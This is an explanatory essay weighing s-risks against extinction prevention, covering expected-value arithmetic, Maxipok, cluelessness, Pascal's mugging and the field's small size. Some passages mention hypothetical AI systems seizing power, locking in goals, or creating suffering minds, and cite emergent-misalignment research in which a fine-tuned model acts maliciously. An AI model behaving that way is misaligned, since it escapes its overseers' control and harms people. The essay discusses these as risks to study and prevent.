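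Even if survival has positive expected value, preventing extinction might not be the best use of anyone's time, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue from urgency and leverage. They say we know of specific threats this century, have reasonable ideas for reducing them, and would affect millions of years by averting one. Changing values today in the hope that they last seems to them less urgent and less reliable. They still recommend a mixture of projects, and suggest that people who care mainly about suffering work on improving the future instead. Their first critic agrees that people with such views should improve the future, but firmly rejects any attempt to make extinction more likely, because it would be uncooperative toward everyone who wants humanity to survive and could cause other catastrophes.

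### An illustrative comparison

Suppose, using invented numbers, that extinction has a probability of 10 per cent and would mean a loss of 1 unit of value, while a worse-than-extinction outcome has a probability of 0.01 per cent. The expected loss from extinction is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 units. For the same expected loss, the other outcome would have to mean a loss of 0.1 ÷ 0.0001 = 1,000 units, which is 1,000 times as bad as extinction.

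A person choosing a career also needs to know how much difference one more worker would make. Suppose a newcomer's impact falls in proportion to the number of people already in the field, so that she achieves a twentieth as much in a field of 2,000 as in an equally promising field of 100. If a twentieth as many people work on the worse-than-extinction outcome as on extinction, that outcome has to be only 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 times as bad as extinction for her to do as much good there.

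| Assumptions | Times as bad, to match the expected loss | Times as bad, for one more worker to do equal good |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,000 | 50 |
| The worse outcome has a probability of 0.0001% | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Extinction has a probability of 1% | 100 | 5 |
| Equal numbers work on each | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The same increase in staff removes a tenth as large a share of the worse risk | 1,000 | 500 |

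Extinction counts as a loss of one unit, which is the value of the good future it would prevent. If a hellish future replaced the good one, that unit would be lost and the misery would count as a further loss, so a loss of 50 units takes the total from +1 to −49. Suppose the hellish future contained as many miserable lives as the good one would have contained happy lives, all equally intense. Someone with an exchange rate of 49, who counts suffering 49 times as heavily as happiness, would reach the 50-unit threshold exactly. Someone who weighs the two equally would count a loss of only 2 units, and would reach the threshold only if the hellish future were far larger or more intense than the good one.

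The rule about falling returns favours the smaller field, but it fails when the field is tiny, because it would make the first worker almost infinitely valuable. The first people in a field may achieve little because nobody has worked out what to do. The 20-to-1 advantage also assumes that both problems are equally easy to reduce, and 80,000 Hours' remark about opportunities gives some reason to doubt this. The comparison supports putting extinction first if hellish outcomes are as unlikely as 80,000 Hours guesses and are not dozens or hundreds of times as bad as extinction. People who doubt either condition can reach the opposite conclusion from the same calculation.

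### Does alignment work already cover s-risks?

Many people who want to prevent extinction work on AI alignment. If alignment would also prevent the worst futures, a separate field devoted to them might have little to add, and there is a good case that it would. An AI that stays under human control cannot seize power, make its own goals permanent or fill computers with suffering minds against its operators' wishes. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also expect a future shaped by human values to be better, on nearly every moral view, than one shaped by an AI with arbitrary values.

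But alignment work leaves open the possibility of a near miss, a cruel ruler with an obedient AI, or conflict between AI systems. Two systems could each serve their own side faithfully and still fight a terrible war. For such reasons, 80,000 Hours says that only some of the AI safety work it recommends seems directly relevant to s-risks. It mentions research on how AI systems interact with one another and with people, and on preventing mistakes in their design or operation from leading to extremely bad outcomes.

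Alignment work could do good overall even if, as the Center on Long-Term Risk fears, it makes a near miss more likely. Suppose that without extra research there is a 50 per cent chance of success, a 49.9 per cent chance of a failure that kills everyone, and a 0.1 per cent chance of a near miss. Extra research changes these to 59.9, 39.9 and 0.2 per cent. The chance of extinction falls by 100 times as much as the chance of a near miss rises, so the research does good overall if a near miss is less than 100 times as bad as extinction. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the example shows only why people could disagree about research that makes success more likely.

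A researcher who urged alignment specialists to work on s-risks argues that it is hard to judge how one more alignment researcher would affect those risks. AI companies would try to align their systems even without altruistic researchers. Work aimed directly at s-risks should have a larger effect, and people could combine it with alignment work. For example, designers might make sure that no small error could turn a helpful system into one that seeks extreme suffering. A separate field would have useful work to do, but much of it requires skills that alignment researchers already have.

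### Whether survivors could correct course

The earlier point that survivors can rethink their ethics and change course is called the option-value argument. For example, if they discover that spreading through space would do more harm than good, they can decide against it.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that this has some value but consider it modest. Future people need better values or a better understanding of the consequences to make a better decision than we would, and they need the will and coordination to act on what they learn. One group that went ahead alone could undo everyone else's restraint. People who met all these conditions would probably manage space settlement fairly well anyway. Most of the expected harm comes from futures in which indifferent or malicious agents are in control and would not stop. In a model where the future's value has a 90 per cent chance of falling between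 −0.9 and +0.9, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the option value at 0.07.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes the same objection in its title. The essay quotes Gloor, who thinks leaving the question to our descendants protects against suffering in exactly the futures that need protection least. Gloor still gives option value some weight, because our descendants will know more and will still have some risks to reduce.

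A commenter on the essay raises the further problem that even careful reflection might lead humanity to accept enormous risks of suffering for the sake of a magnificent future. Anyone who leaves the decision to humanity is trusting other people's values as well as their intelligence.

Lock-in removes options just as extinction does. Anyone who values the ability to correct mistakes therefore has a reason to prevent both.

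### Securing survival or improving the future

In *Introducing Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025) challenges the priority on extinction on different grounds. He argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves roughly as much priority as survival itself. He mainly means making good futures excellent, but adds that s-risks might be the top priority, depending on a person's values and on how much anyone can do to reduce these risks.

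As an illustration, he supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival and that a future in which it survives would be worth 10 per cent of the best feasible future. Removing every threat to survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of such a future, a gain of 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future ideal would add 72 per cent (80 per cent × 90 per cent), 36 times as much. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 per cent of the best would do as much good as eliminating all risk to survival.

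Those figures compare complete solutions to the two problems, and nobody can completely solve either. MacAskill considers the difficulty of improving the future the strongest argument against his view, so he doesn't claim that such work comes first. But he also points out that a world on the brink of extinction is probably badly coordinated or poorly led. If it survives, its future may be worse than average, which would make saving it less valuable than it seems.

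Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, attacks a rule that Bostrom called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. They imagine that governments can form a world state that would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but would also make all future civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. They write the change in expected value as

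(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b),

where P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it, x marks the proposed action and b marks doing nothing. With K_b set at 1, the world state gains 0.01 from greater safety and loses 0.05 in quality, for a total of −0.04. Maxipok recommends it anyway.

Maxipok also treats an empty future and a hellish one alike, which is the flaw that Althaus and Gloor found in the term "existential risk". A policy that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point but raised the risk of permanent torture by the same amount would leave the chance of an OK outcome unchanged. So Maxipok is no reason to put extinction before worse-than-extinction outcomes. Justifying that order requires separate claims about how likely each is and how much anyone can do to prevent it.

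One such claim is that extinction certainly lasts, while other changes tend to fade over time. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the same paper, gives two reasons why other changes could last too. Advanced AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, using copies and backups to check that their goals had not changed. Groups that settled different star systems might also defend them almost indefinitely, which would preserve the original division of space. MacAskill and Assadi judge that some form of lock-in, or a similarly persistent effect, is at least as likely this century as extinction. If they are right, permanence is not a reason to put extinction first.

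### Can anyone tell which actions help?

People might not know how to prevent a lasting bad state even if one is possible. Public-health workers can watch for a dangerous virus now, but to prevent suffering caused by a future AI, researchers may have to predict how people will build it and how it will behave in a world it has transformed. 80,000 Hours notes that current work on s-risks tends to be research and recruiting people into the field. It urges people to understand the subject well before they try anything more substantial.

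The usual reply is the lock-in argument already described, that it is enough to influence which of a few lasting states comes about. One way might be to shape the goals of the first powerful AI systems, since an agent pursues its goals in many circumstances.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide to s-risks, has since raised the deeper problem that we cannot conceive of many of the futures that matter (DiGiovanni 2025, *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*). An expected-value calculation needs a list of outcomes, and the missing ones might change the answer. We also cannot assume that they cancel out, since each new consideration we discover may favour one side. So the difference in value between two projects might lie anywhere from, say, −50 to +60, with no good reason to choose a number in between. DiGiovanni concludes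 that people trying to do the most good impartially should suspend judgement about which project is better.

He considers steering the world towards one lasting state rather than another one of the strongest replies, but finds two gaps in it. We would have to know which state is better, but we can only roughly imagine each one. We would also have to know that our efforts would move the world towards the better state and not a third one. For example, helping the United States win a race to build advanced AI might spread liberal democratic values but also, through haste, make a misaligned AI more likely.

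Others think he goes too far. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear how coarse a person's understanding must be before she should stop trusting her best guess, and says such guesses can justify action in at least some contrived cases. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* agrees that our ignorance should make us modest, but says some impartial reasons to act need not rest on an estimate of total welfare. DiGiovanni's later summary, *Cluelessness*, limits the conclusion to impartial altruism and says it does not follow that nothing we do matters.

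If DiGiovanni is right, the long-term argument for preventing extinction fails too, because nobody can tell whether billions of years of survival would do more good than harm. People who put extinction first can still argue that it would kill everyone now alive, so preventing it would benefit them whatever happens in the distant future. MacAskill also accepts that special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival. Most efforts to prevent s-risks would have no comparable benefit if the predictions behind them about the far future turned out to be worthless.

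## The view that the argument is a Pascal's mugging

People who prioritise preventing extinction accept the s-risk argument's method of multiplying probabilities by stakes but reach a different conclusion. Sceptics who call the argument a Pascal's mugging think the method itself is flawed, because with large enough stakes it can justify almost anything.

### From the wager to the mugging

The name comes from the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that people who can't tell whether God exists should bet that he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* presents this as a table of payoffs in which believers gain infinite happiness if God exists and every other outcome is finite. Let p be the probability that God exists, and f the value of having believed if he doesn't. The expected value of believing is p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f, which is infinite for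 any ordinary p above zero, however small. The expected value of not believing is finite, so believing has the higher expected value.

Many people distrust the infinity in that sum. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, showed that a large enough finite number causes the same problem. In his story, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. The arrows are shorthand for repeated powers, so 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes 7.6 trillion levels high. 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still. Most people would dismiss the threat. Yudkowsky worried that an AI without that instinct might calculate the expected value and pay.

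Suppose a mugger demands $5 from a woman and threatens to kill 10^30 people if she refuses. She thinks the probability that he will do it is 10^-20. The expected loss from refusing is then 10^-20 × 10^30 = 10^10, or ten billion deaths, more than the number of people now alive. Even if her $5 would otherwise have saved a child's life, paying the mugger saves more lives in expectation.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) replaced the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal thinks there may be a one in a thousand chance that he would. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal finds it much harder to believe, since he doubts the man has that much money. So the mugger claims that he can grant any finite amount of happiness by magic. Pascal thinks there is a one in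 10 quadrillion (10^-16) chance that the mugger has this power and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the expected value of the deal is 10^-16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99 happy days, and he hands over the wallet.

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that someone who has resolved never to give in to blackmail can ignore the mugger's threat, but that resolution gives her no reason to refuse a gift. The argument for preventing s-risks doesn't involve a blackmailer either, so a rule against giving in to blackmail doesn't answer it.

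### Why doubt alone is not enough

If the woman lowers her probability to 10^-40, the mugger can raise the number of victims to 10^50, and the expected loss is ten billion again. She can stop him only if her probability falls fast enough as the number rises. The table shows the expected deaths for four ways her probability might change with the number, all starting from 10^-20.

| How her probability responds | 10^30 victims | 10^40 victims | 10^50 victims |
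|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 10^10 | 10^20 | 10^30 |
| It falls tenfold for each hundredfold rise in victims | 10^10 | 10^15 | 10^20 |
| It falls tenfold for each tenfold rise | 10^10 | 10^10 | 10^10 |
| It falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise | 10^10 | 1 | 10^-10 |

If the probability falls in proportion as the stakes rise, the mugger gains nothing by exaggerating. But the expected loss is still ten billion, so she should pay. She can justify refusing only if her probability was far lower to begin with, or if it falls faster than the stakes rise.

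Pascal's answer about the money suggests one reason why the probability might fall as the promise grows. Larger promises are more likely to come from liars, because an honest man can promise only what he has. Peter Baumann notes in *Counting on numbers* (2009) that Bostrom's mugger never objects to this reasoning. Pascal himself abandons it when he names a single probability for any promise before hearing its size. If he had waited, and then put the chance of receiving 10^18 happy days below 10^-18, he would have kept his wallet.

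Yudkowsky doubts that the probability falls fast enough because of a formal version of Occam's razor, in which each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. Magic powers take many bits to describe, so they are extremely improbable to begin with. But once a hypothesis includes them, increasing the number of victims takes few extra bits. Adding an arrow to 3↑↑↑3 might divide the probability by ten or a hundred, while the number of victims grows beyond comprehension. A commenter on his post thought that a threat so convenient for the mugger must be a lie. Another replied that even if the chance of her being wrong were only one over the square root of the number of victims, the expected harm would still be unimaginably large.

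Yudkowsky later said that Bostrom's figures were too small to show the problem he had in mind, because he was willing to put the probability that a random stranger has such powers below 1 in 10^18. He also thought that harms confined to the visible universe, which has about 10^80 atoms, shouldn't cause the problem. S-risks mostly fall within that limit, since even an AI that spread across galaxies could run only a limited number of minds. But a calculation like the one with 10^30 victims also falls well within it, and there a guessed probability of 10^-20 determines the result.

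### How an argument about s-risks becomes a mugging

The four-step argument for putting worse-than-death scenarios first depends on the claim that their extreme disutility balances their low probability. A sceptic can reply that Pascal's mugger makes the same claim.

Anyone can increase the suffering in a scenario just by describing more of it. Someone who has imagined a trillion minds in torment for a thousand years can extend this to a million years, run each mind a thousand times faster and put a second set of copies around another star. Those changes multiply the suffering by 1,000 × 1,000 × 2, or two million, without anyone learning anything new about the world.

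In an exchange on an online forum, one writer suggested that it might be rational to devote a whole life to reducing s-risks, because the suffering could be infinite. A commenter answered that the universe contains a finite number of atoms and will eventually run down, and asked how this was not Pascal's mugging. The writer replied that nobody could rule out travel to other universes. The commenter then asked how that differed from saying that nobody can rule out God. The two claims hardly differ. If the suffering is infinite, any probability above zero is enough to justify acting, as in Pascal's original wager.

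There is also little direct evidence for checking the probability. Nobody has observed an AI locking in its goals for good or filling computers with suffering minds, so there are no past cases from which to estimate a frequency. The philosopher David Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, argues that without good evidence, a strong claim about the distant future should get a tiny probability by default. Such claims can rule each other out. The probabilities of a thousand mutually exclusive futures can't add up to more than one, so on average each gets at most one in a thousand, and people can imagine far more than a thousand futures. One of his examples is a dictator called Carol who will torture all living beings for a very long time. This would be an enormous s-risk, but nobody should plan for it because it is so improbable.

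Thorstad mainly targets the case for preventing extinction, particularly the claim that even a 1 per cent chance of a vast future is enough to support it. He objects that people make this move repeatedly, and that each use makes their case a hundred times weaker. The same reasoning applies to s-risks. Suppose a scenario requires that digital minds can suffer, that an AI gains permanent control, that it has some reason to create suffering minds, and that people today can do something about it. If each claim has a 1 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is one in 100 million. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher whom Thorstad criticises, replied that his 1 per cent was meant to illustrate how expected value works, not to replace evidence. He also finds such invented dystopias far less credible than the claim he was discussing, that the risk of extinction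 is high now and will later fall sharply.

The sceptic's best evidence that the argument is a Pascal's mugging is how its proponents respond when a scenario turns out to be less likely than they thought. If researchers show that it is a thousand times less likely, and the proponents answer that the stakes are so large that this makes no difference, then no discovery about AI would change their minds.

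### Do opposite claims cancel out?

A natural reply to any mugger is to imagine another who offers the opposite deal. Critics of Pascal's wager imagine a god who saves only sceptics, or a "perverse master" who punishes the people who wager for him (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*). Belief and unbelief then both have a chance of infinite reward, so expected value no longer favours either.

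Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, thinks that when the stakes are finite, opposite possibilities cancel only if they are equally probable. He imagines an urn with 999,999 black marbles and one white one, and two lottery tickets with the same prize, one of which wins if the marble drawn is black and the other if it is white. If the prize is infinite, both tickets have infinite expected value, yet anybody would choose black. If the prize is enormous but finite, expected value agrees with common sense, because the black ticket is worth 999,999 times as much as the white one. Duncan also argues that we have no good grounds for thinking the Christian god more probable than one who favours sceptics, but he recognises that the many gods objection depends on this claim.

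When the stakes are high, the opposing probabilities must be almost exactly equal to cancel out. Suppose the woman gives a probability p to the claim that refusing will kill 10^30 people, and q to the claim that paying will kill them, perhaps because a rival magician punishes people who give in to threats. Paying saves (p − q) × 10^30 lives in expectation. If p is 10^-20 and q is 99.99 per cent of p, the difference is 10^-24, and paying still saves a million lives in expectation. For the expected gain to fall below one life, she would have to know that p and q match to within one part in ten billion.

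She can't match guesses that precisely, and she has some evidence on each side. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, which favours paying. Another thought that someone who opens with an outrageous claim for profit has forfeited that trust. Opposite possibilities do cancel when she has exactly the same reason to believe each. For example, typing random letters might cause a disaster in some other world, but for all anyone knows it might just as easily prevent one.

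Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, doubts that everyday choices balance so neatly. In his dialogue, a mugger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint of beer, because the brewery also makes the only vaccine against a coming plague and can't pay its electricity bill. The descendant gives the plague one chance in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, which makes one in a quadrillion for both. Ten quadrillion people might live in the future, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. He then says that humanity will almost certainly die out early, which cuts the figure to a tenth of a life, still well worth the price of a beer.

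The mugger's second lesson is worse, because it applies to everyday choices. Driving to one shop might cause a collision with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Shopping at the other might keep it in business long enough for its bright orange packaging to irritate a future leader into a rash decision. Pascal hopes that these possibilities cancel out, but the mugger replies that there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly, and that even the smallest difference would determine which shop to choose. An expected-value maximiser who takes this seriously has to worry about human extinction even when buying groceries.

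The chance that an AI will instead create 10^30 blissful minds is no reason to ignore the chance of torment, just as the chance of a pay rise is no reason to cancel fire insurance. But an equal chance that a project to reduce s-risks makes torment more likely would cancel the case for that project. Suppose the project lowers the probability of a hellish future by a but raises it by b through some other route, such as a near miss. If that future has a disutility of D, the project is worth (a − b) × D. A larger D makes the decision more important but is not evidence about whether a is greater than b.

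### High stakes do not make a mugging

Yudkowsky has said he regrets inventing the term, because people use it for any charitable appeal with high stakes, whatever the probability. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), he explains the mistake using the example of cryonics, the freezing of people who have died in the hope that future technology can revive them. A critic hears that the payoff could be a thousand extra years of life, and notices that a payoff so large would justify the gamble even at a tiny probability. He then assumes that the probability must be tiny, although the size of the payoff is not evidence of that.

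This protest doesn't necessarily help people who worry about s-risks, because someone can reject the charge of mugging and still think worse-than-death scenarios very unlikely. In the same essay, Yudkowsky considers that a revived patient might wake up in a dystopia where she isn't allowed to die, but he dismisses the possibility as too "exotic" to offset the good ones.

An essay on an online forum argues that the Pascal's-mugging worry doesn't apply to probabilities of one in a million or higher, because people sensibly act on such risks all the time. Fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because an engine failed, yet pilots train for engine failure throughout their careers, and nobody thinks they have been tricked into it. The chance that an asteroid large enough to end civilisation will hit Earth in a given century is perhaps one in a million to one in ten million, and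 most people are glad that astronomers look for such asteroids.

Yudkowsky is stricter in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, where he writes that someone who plans her life around a one-in-10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certain to fail in practice. A hellish future with a probability of one in 100,000 would pass the forum essay's test but fail his. The forum essay's examples are also backed by data that s-risks lack. Engineers can count engine failures over millions of flights, and astronomers have a record of past impacts. A commenter on the essay suggested that even much smaller probabilities are acceptable with this kind of support, and that the suspicious ones are those people have more or less made up, which could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

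Sceptics can make up numbers too. Yudkowsky recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi dismissed a nuclear chain reaction as a "remote possibility". When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Yudkowsky sees no physical reason for a figure as low as ten per cent, and suspects that Fermi might have said one in ten thousand if he had expected Rabi's reply. Someone who puts the probability of an s-risk at 10^-20 needs a reason just as much as someone who puts it at 1 per cent. Yudkowsky adds that people often produce low figures by multiplying the probabilities of all the conditions that one scenario requires and leaving out the other ways the same thing could happen.

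The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* first objects to that omission. It grants that ignoring extremely unlikely events may be the only sane way to avoid a mugging, but denies that s-risks are that unlikely. It argues that s-risks have many independent causes, so a proof that digital minds are impossible would not lower the risk of factory farming on other planets. It adds that cruelty, indifference and nature have all caused mass suffering before. New technology keeps adding ways to cause harm, and in a larger population, a disaster affecting only a small part could still involve astronomical suffering.

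The Center gives no probability, and its reasons differ in strength. Counting the routes to an s-risk helps only if some of them are already fairly likely. Ten independent routes with one chance in 10,000 each add up to about one in 1,000, but ten routes at 10^-20 add up to only 10^-19. The argument from familiar mechanisms is stronger, because factory farms are evidence about how people behave, and that evidence doesn't depend on how large the stakes are. But it supports suffering as a by-product much better than it supports an AI that torments people for ever. The argument from population makes it easier to reach the quantity of suffering that counts as an s-risk, but it gives no reason to expect a future worse than an empty one. So the Center has a reasonable case that s-risks as a broad class are not a mugging, but a much weaker case for the worst scenarios.

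The Center on Long-Term Risk's argument for focusing on the worst futures also does not have the form of a Pascal's mugging, because it fails if those futures are too unlikely.

### One person's chance of making a difference

Even if a hellish future is fairly likely, the chance that any particular person prevents it is tiny. The same is true of a voter's chance of deciding an election. With ten million voters, that chance is roughly one to ten in ten million, depending on how close the race is. Suppose the better party would do $100 worth of good for each of ten million citizens, or $1 billion in total. At one chance in ten million, a vote for it is worth $100 in expectation. In a country ten times as large, the vote is still worth $100, because the chance is a tenth as big and the total benefit is ten times as big.

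Voting is not a Pascal's mugging, although a mugger could present a similar calculation. Somebody will certainly win the election, and the voters together decide who. Each vote has a tiny chance of deciding the result only because ten million people share the decision. Yudkowsky draws the same distinction in a note at the end of his essay on half-rationality. A dollar given to a large project can raise its chance of success only very slightly, and he doesn't count this as Pascal's wager. It becomes one if the whole project has only a tiny chance of success and someone uses the size of the payoff to shut down further discussion.

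The table applies this to 1,000 people working to prevent a hellish future, with invented numbers.

| Chance of the hellish future | Share of that chance they could remove together | Chance that their joint work prevents it | Chance per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | A tenth | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 10 | One part in 10^14 | 1 in 10^15 | 1 in 10^18 |
| 1 in 10^15 | All of it | 1 in 10^15 | 1 in 10^18 |

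In the first row, each worker has about the same chance of making the difference as the voter, and the joint effort has a small but ordinary chance of mattering. In the second, the disaster is quite likely, but paying people to work on it would still be a mugging, because even together they can do almost nothing about it. A defender of s-risk work therefore has to show both that the outcome is likely enough and that a serious effort by everyone involved would have a real chance of changing it.

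Judging each small effort separately can make almost any precaution look pointless. By one rough estimate, looking both ways before crossing a road prevents a serious injury about eight times in a million crossings. Over seventy years of daily crossings, those chances add up to roughly one in five.

### A test for any such argument

A reader who meets an argument of this kind, about s-risks or anything else, can put four questions to it:

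1. How likely is the outcome, judged before anyone says how bad it would be? The four-step forum argument fails here, because it contains no probability at all.
2. If the probability turned out to be a thousand times lower, would the person making the argument change the conclusion, or just describe a larger harm?
3. If everyone who might work on the problem did so, what is the chance that they would change the outcome? A tiny answer means a mugging, even if the outcome itself is likely.
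4. Is there equally good reason to think that the same action would make the outcome more likely? If so, a larger harm gives no more reason to act than to refrain.

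## How little attention the subject gets, and why

People who think s-risks are wrongly neglected and people who prioritize preventing extinction agree that very few researchers work on s-risks, but they disagree about why. If people avoid the subject because it frightens them, they may be leaving easy and important work undone. If they have considered these outcomes and found them too unlikely to plan for, the field may be about the right size.

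### People and money

In September 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people in the world were working explicitly on reducing s-risks. In 2026, its career guide chapter *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* put the number of people researching AI alignment and control at "probably around 1,000". On these figures, alignment and control have at least 20 researchers for every person working explicitly on s-risks.

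Both numbers are rough, since the first is a four-year-old upper limit and the second is a round figure that depends on who counts as an alignment researcher. The word "explicitly" also leaves out people whose work may reduce s-risks under another name. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk contributed to the first paper on emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples behaves maliciously in unrelated situations. The Center studies this because it considers malicious AI characters an especially worrying failure from an s-risk perspective. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have done follow-up work. A researcher at either company could run the same experiment as someone at the Center but count only as an alignment researcher.

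Staff lists are consistent with the low figure. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page names nine staff and four research affiliates. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, lists 17 employees for 2024 in its *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry, but the Center's annual review mentions several departures since then, including those of its executive director and research director. The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) reported having seven people at the end of 2025, many of them part-time, equivalent to about five full-time employees. Its *Team* page still lists seven, excluding advisers. Together, the two groups have about 20 people, including affiliates and part-timers.

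Their budgets are small too. The Center on Long-Term Risk spent £2.36 million in 2024, up from £1.72 million in 2022, while its income fell from £3.38 million to £2.31 million. Its *2025 Budget* set aside just under £1.5 million, excluding its grantmaking fund. The Center for Reducing Suffering has usually spent about $125,000 a year and expected to need at least $200,000 in 2026. In explaining its small budget, a co-founder said that salaries were moderate and that he did not need a regular one himself.

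At about $1.30 to the pound, those last two budgets total roughly $2.2 million a year. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending on alignment and control at about $1 billion, more than 400 times as much. The gap in money is much wider than the gap in people, probably because alignment research often happens at AI companies, where staff and computing are expensive. The number of researchers is a better guide to how much thought the subject gets.

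Few people work on most of the problems that advanced AI might cause, so the small number working on s-risks is not evidence that people find the subject too horrible to work on. 80,000 Hours says that only tens of people focus directly on stopping anyone from using AI to concentrate power, although it ranks that among the world's three most pressing problems. It knows of only a handful working on how society should treat digital minds. Both subjects get little attention even though they are much easier to discuss than endless torment, so much of the neglect of s-risks may have nothing to do with suffering.

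The field has grown from almost nothing. When the Center on Long-Term Risk began in 2013, volunteers did all of its work, and according to its *Transparency* page, it spent $28,422 the following year.

### What documents on AI risk cover

In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited researchers in the field, and the heads of three leading AI companies. The statement does not mention suffering, but it is only one sentence long and had to leave most things out for hundreds of people to sign it.

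*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is a research agenda of about 400 questions, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. It lists the main dangers as loss of control, misuse, war and authoritarian lock-in. Barnett and Scher think loss of control would probably lead to extinction. The list does not include suffering, although a permanent tyranny could involve a great deal of it.

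Barnett and Scher also rate how much of each danger remains under four ways of governing AI. They rate their preferred plan, an internationally agreed halt, "low" for loss of control, misuse and war, but "mid" for bad lock-in. For lock-in, they also rate two of the other three plans "mid", and a race led by the US government "high". A reader who worried most about a permanent, cruel regime would have less reason to prefer the halt than one who worried most about extinction, so leaving suffering off a list of dangers can affect which policy looks best.

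Textbooks influence what newcomers think the field is about. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a long chapter of a textbook on AI safety, covers s-risks in only three paragraphs, labelled an "optional note". The passage before it, on people losing their sense of purpose, has the same label. The s-risk note describes trillions of artificial minds working in terrible conditions, and simulations whose inhabitants suffer. Grey and Segerie say that these scenarios may seem like science fiction but that some researchers think they deserve consideration. The main text discusses cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and mass unemployment at length.

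There are also signs of growing interest. 80,000 Hours, an influential careers adviser, now includes both s-risks and the moral status of digital minds among its "emerging priorities". Its archive has 11 items tagged "S-risks", compared with 18 on digital minds, 29 on power-seeking AI and 36 on nuclear war. Five of the 11 have appeared since March 2025. Nine are podcast interviews, most of them mainly about something else, such as AI and democracy or how to feed people through a nuclear winter. The only one with s-risks in its title is the 2022 profile, which 80,000 Hours describes as exploratory. More of its readers are therefore likely to come across the subject in passing than to study it.

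### Aversion to the thought

In the 2016 Center on Long-Term Risk essay that distinguished suffering risks (s-risks) from existential risks, Althaus and Gloor give several psychological reasons for the neglect. The first is that people avoid thinking about horrors. Working on s-risks requires thinking about immense suffering regularly, which Althaus and Gloor say is often demotivating and may lead to depression.

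Extinction is also horrible to think about, so aversion alone does not explain why it gets so much more attention than worse-than-death scenarios. Althaus and Gloor answer that someone trying to prevent extinction can draw inspiration from the flourishing future she hopes to save, while someone trying to prevent a hellish future has to study how it might come about. This is plausible, but they cite no experiment comparing how people react to the two subjects.

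Aversion can also keep people away from a problem without changing how likely they think it is. A medical student may decide that she couldn't bear to work with dying children without coming to believe that fewer children die. If AI researchers avoid s-risks for the same reason, the field will be too small, but their probability estimates may still be sound. Showing that they underestimate the danger would require evidence of a bias that affects their beliefs.

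### Optimism and wishful thinking

One such bias is optimism bias, the tendency to expect good things to happen more often than they do and to underestimate how likely or how severe bad things will be. Althaus and Gloor cite a brain-imaging experiment by Sharot and colleagues (2007), *Neural mechanisms mediating optimism bias*. Participants remembered past events in their own lives and imagined future ones, such as winning an award or the end of a relationship. They tended to imagine good future events as closer in time and more vivid than bad ones. Two brain regions involved in emotion were more active when participants imagined good future events than bad ones, and in one of these regions the difference was larger in people who scored higher on a test of optimism.

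The experiment asked people about their own lives, and nobody in it estimated the chance of an s-risk or any other catastrophe. People who are optimistic about their own lives may still be pessimistic about the next century. Optimism bias should also make people underestimate extinction, so it may help to explain why the public pays little attention to either danger. It is much less help in explaining why specialists who worry about extinction rarely worry about s-risks, because some of them are already very pessimistic. Barnett and Scher, for example, think that AI will probably kill everyone unless governments intervene.

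Wishful thinking means judging an outcome more probable because one wants it to happen. Althaus and Gloor suspect it in the effective altruists who privately expected the future to contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. They argue that such an extreme forecast would need an enormous amount of evidence, and that the history of happiness and suffering so far doesn't provide it.

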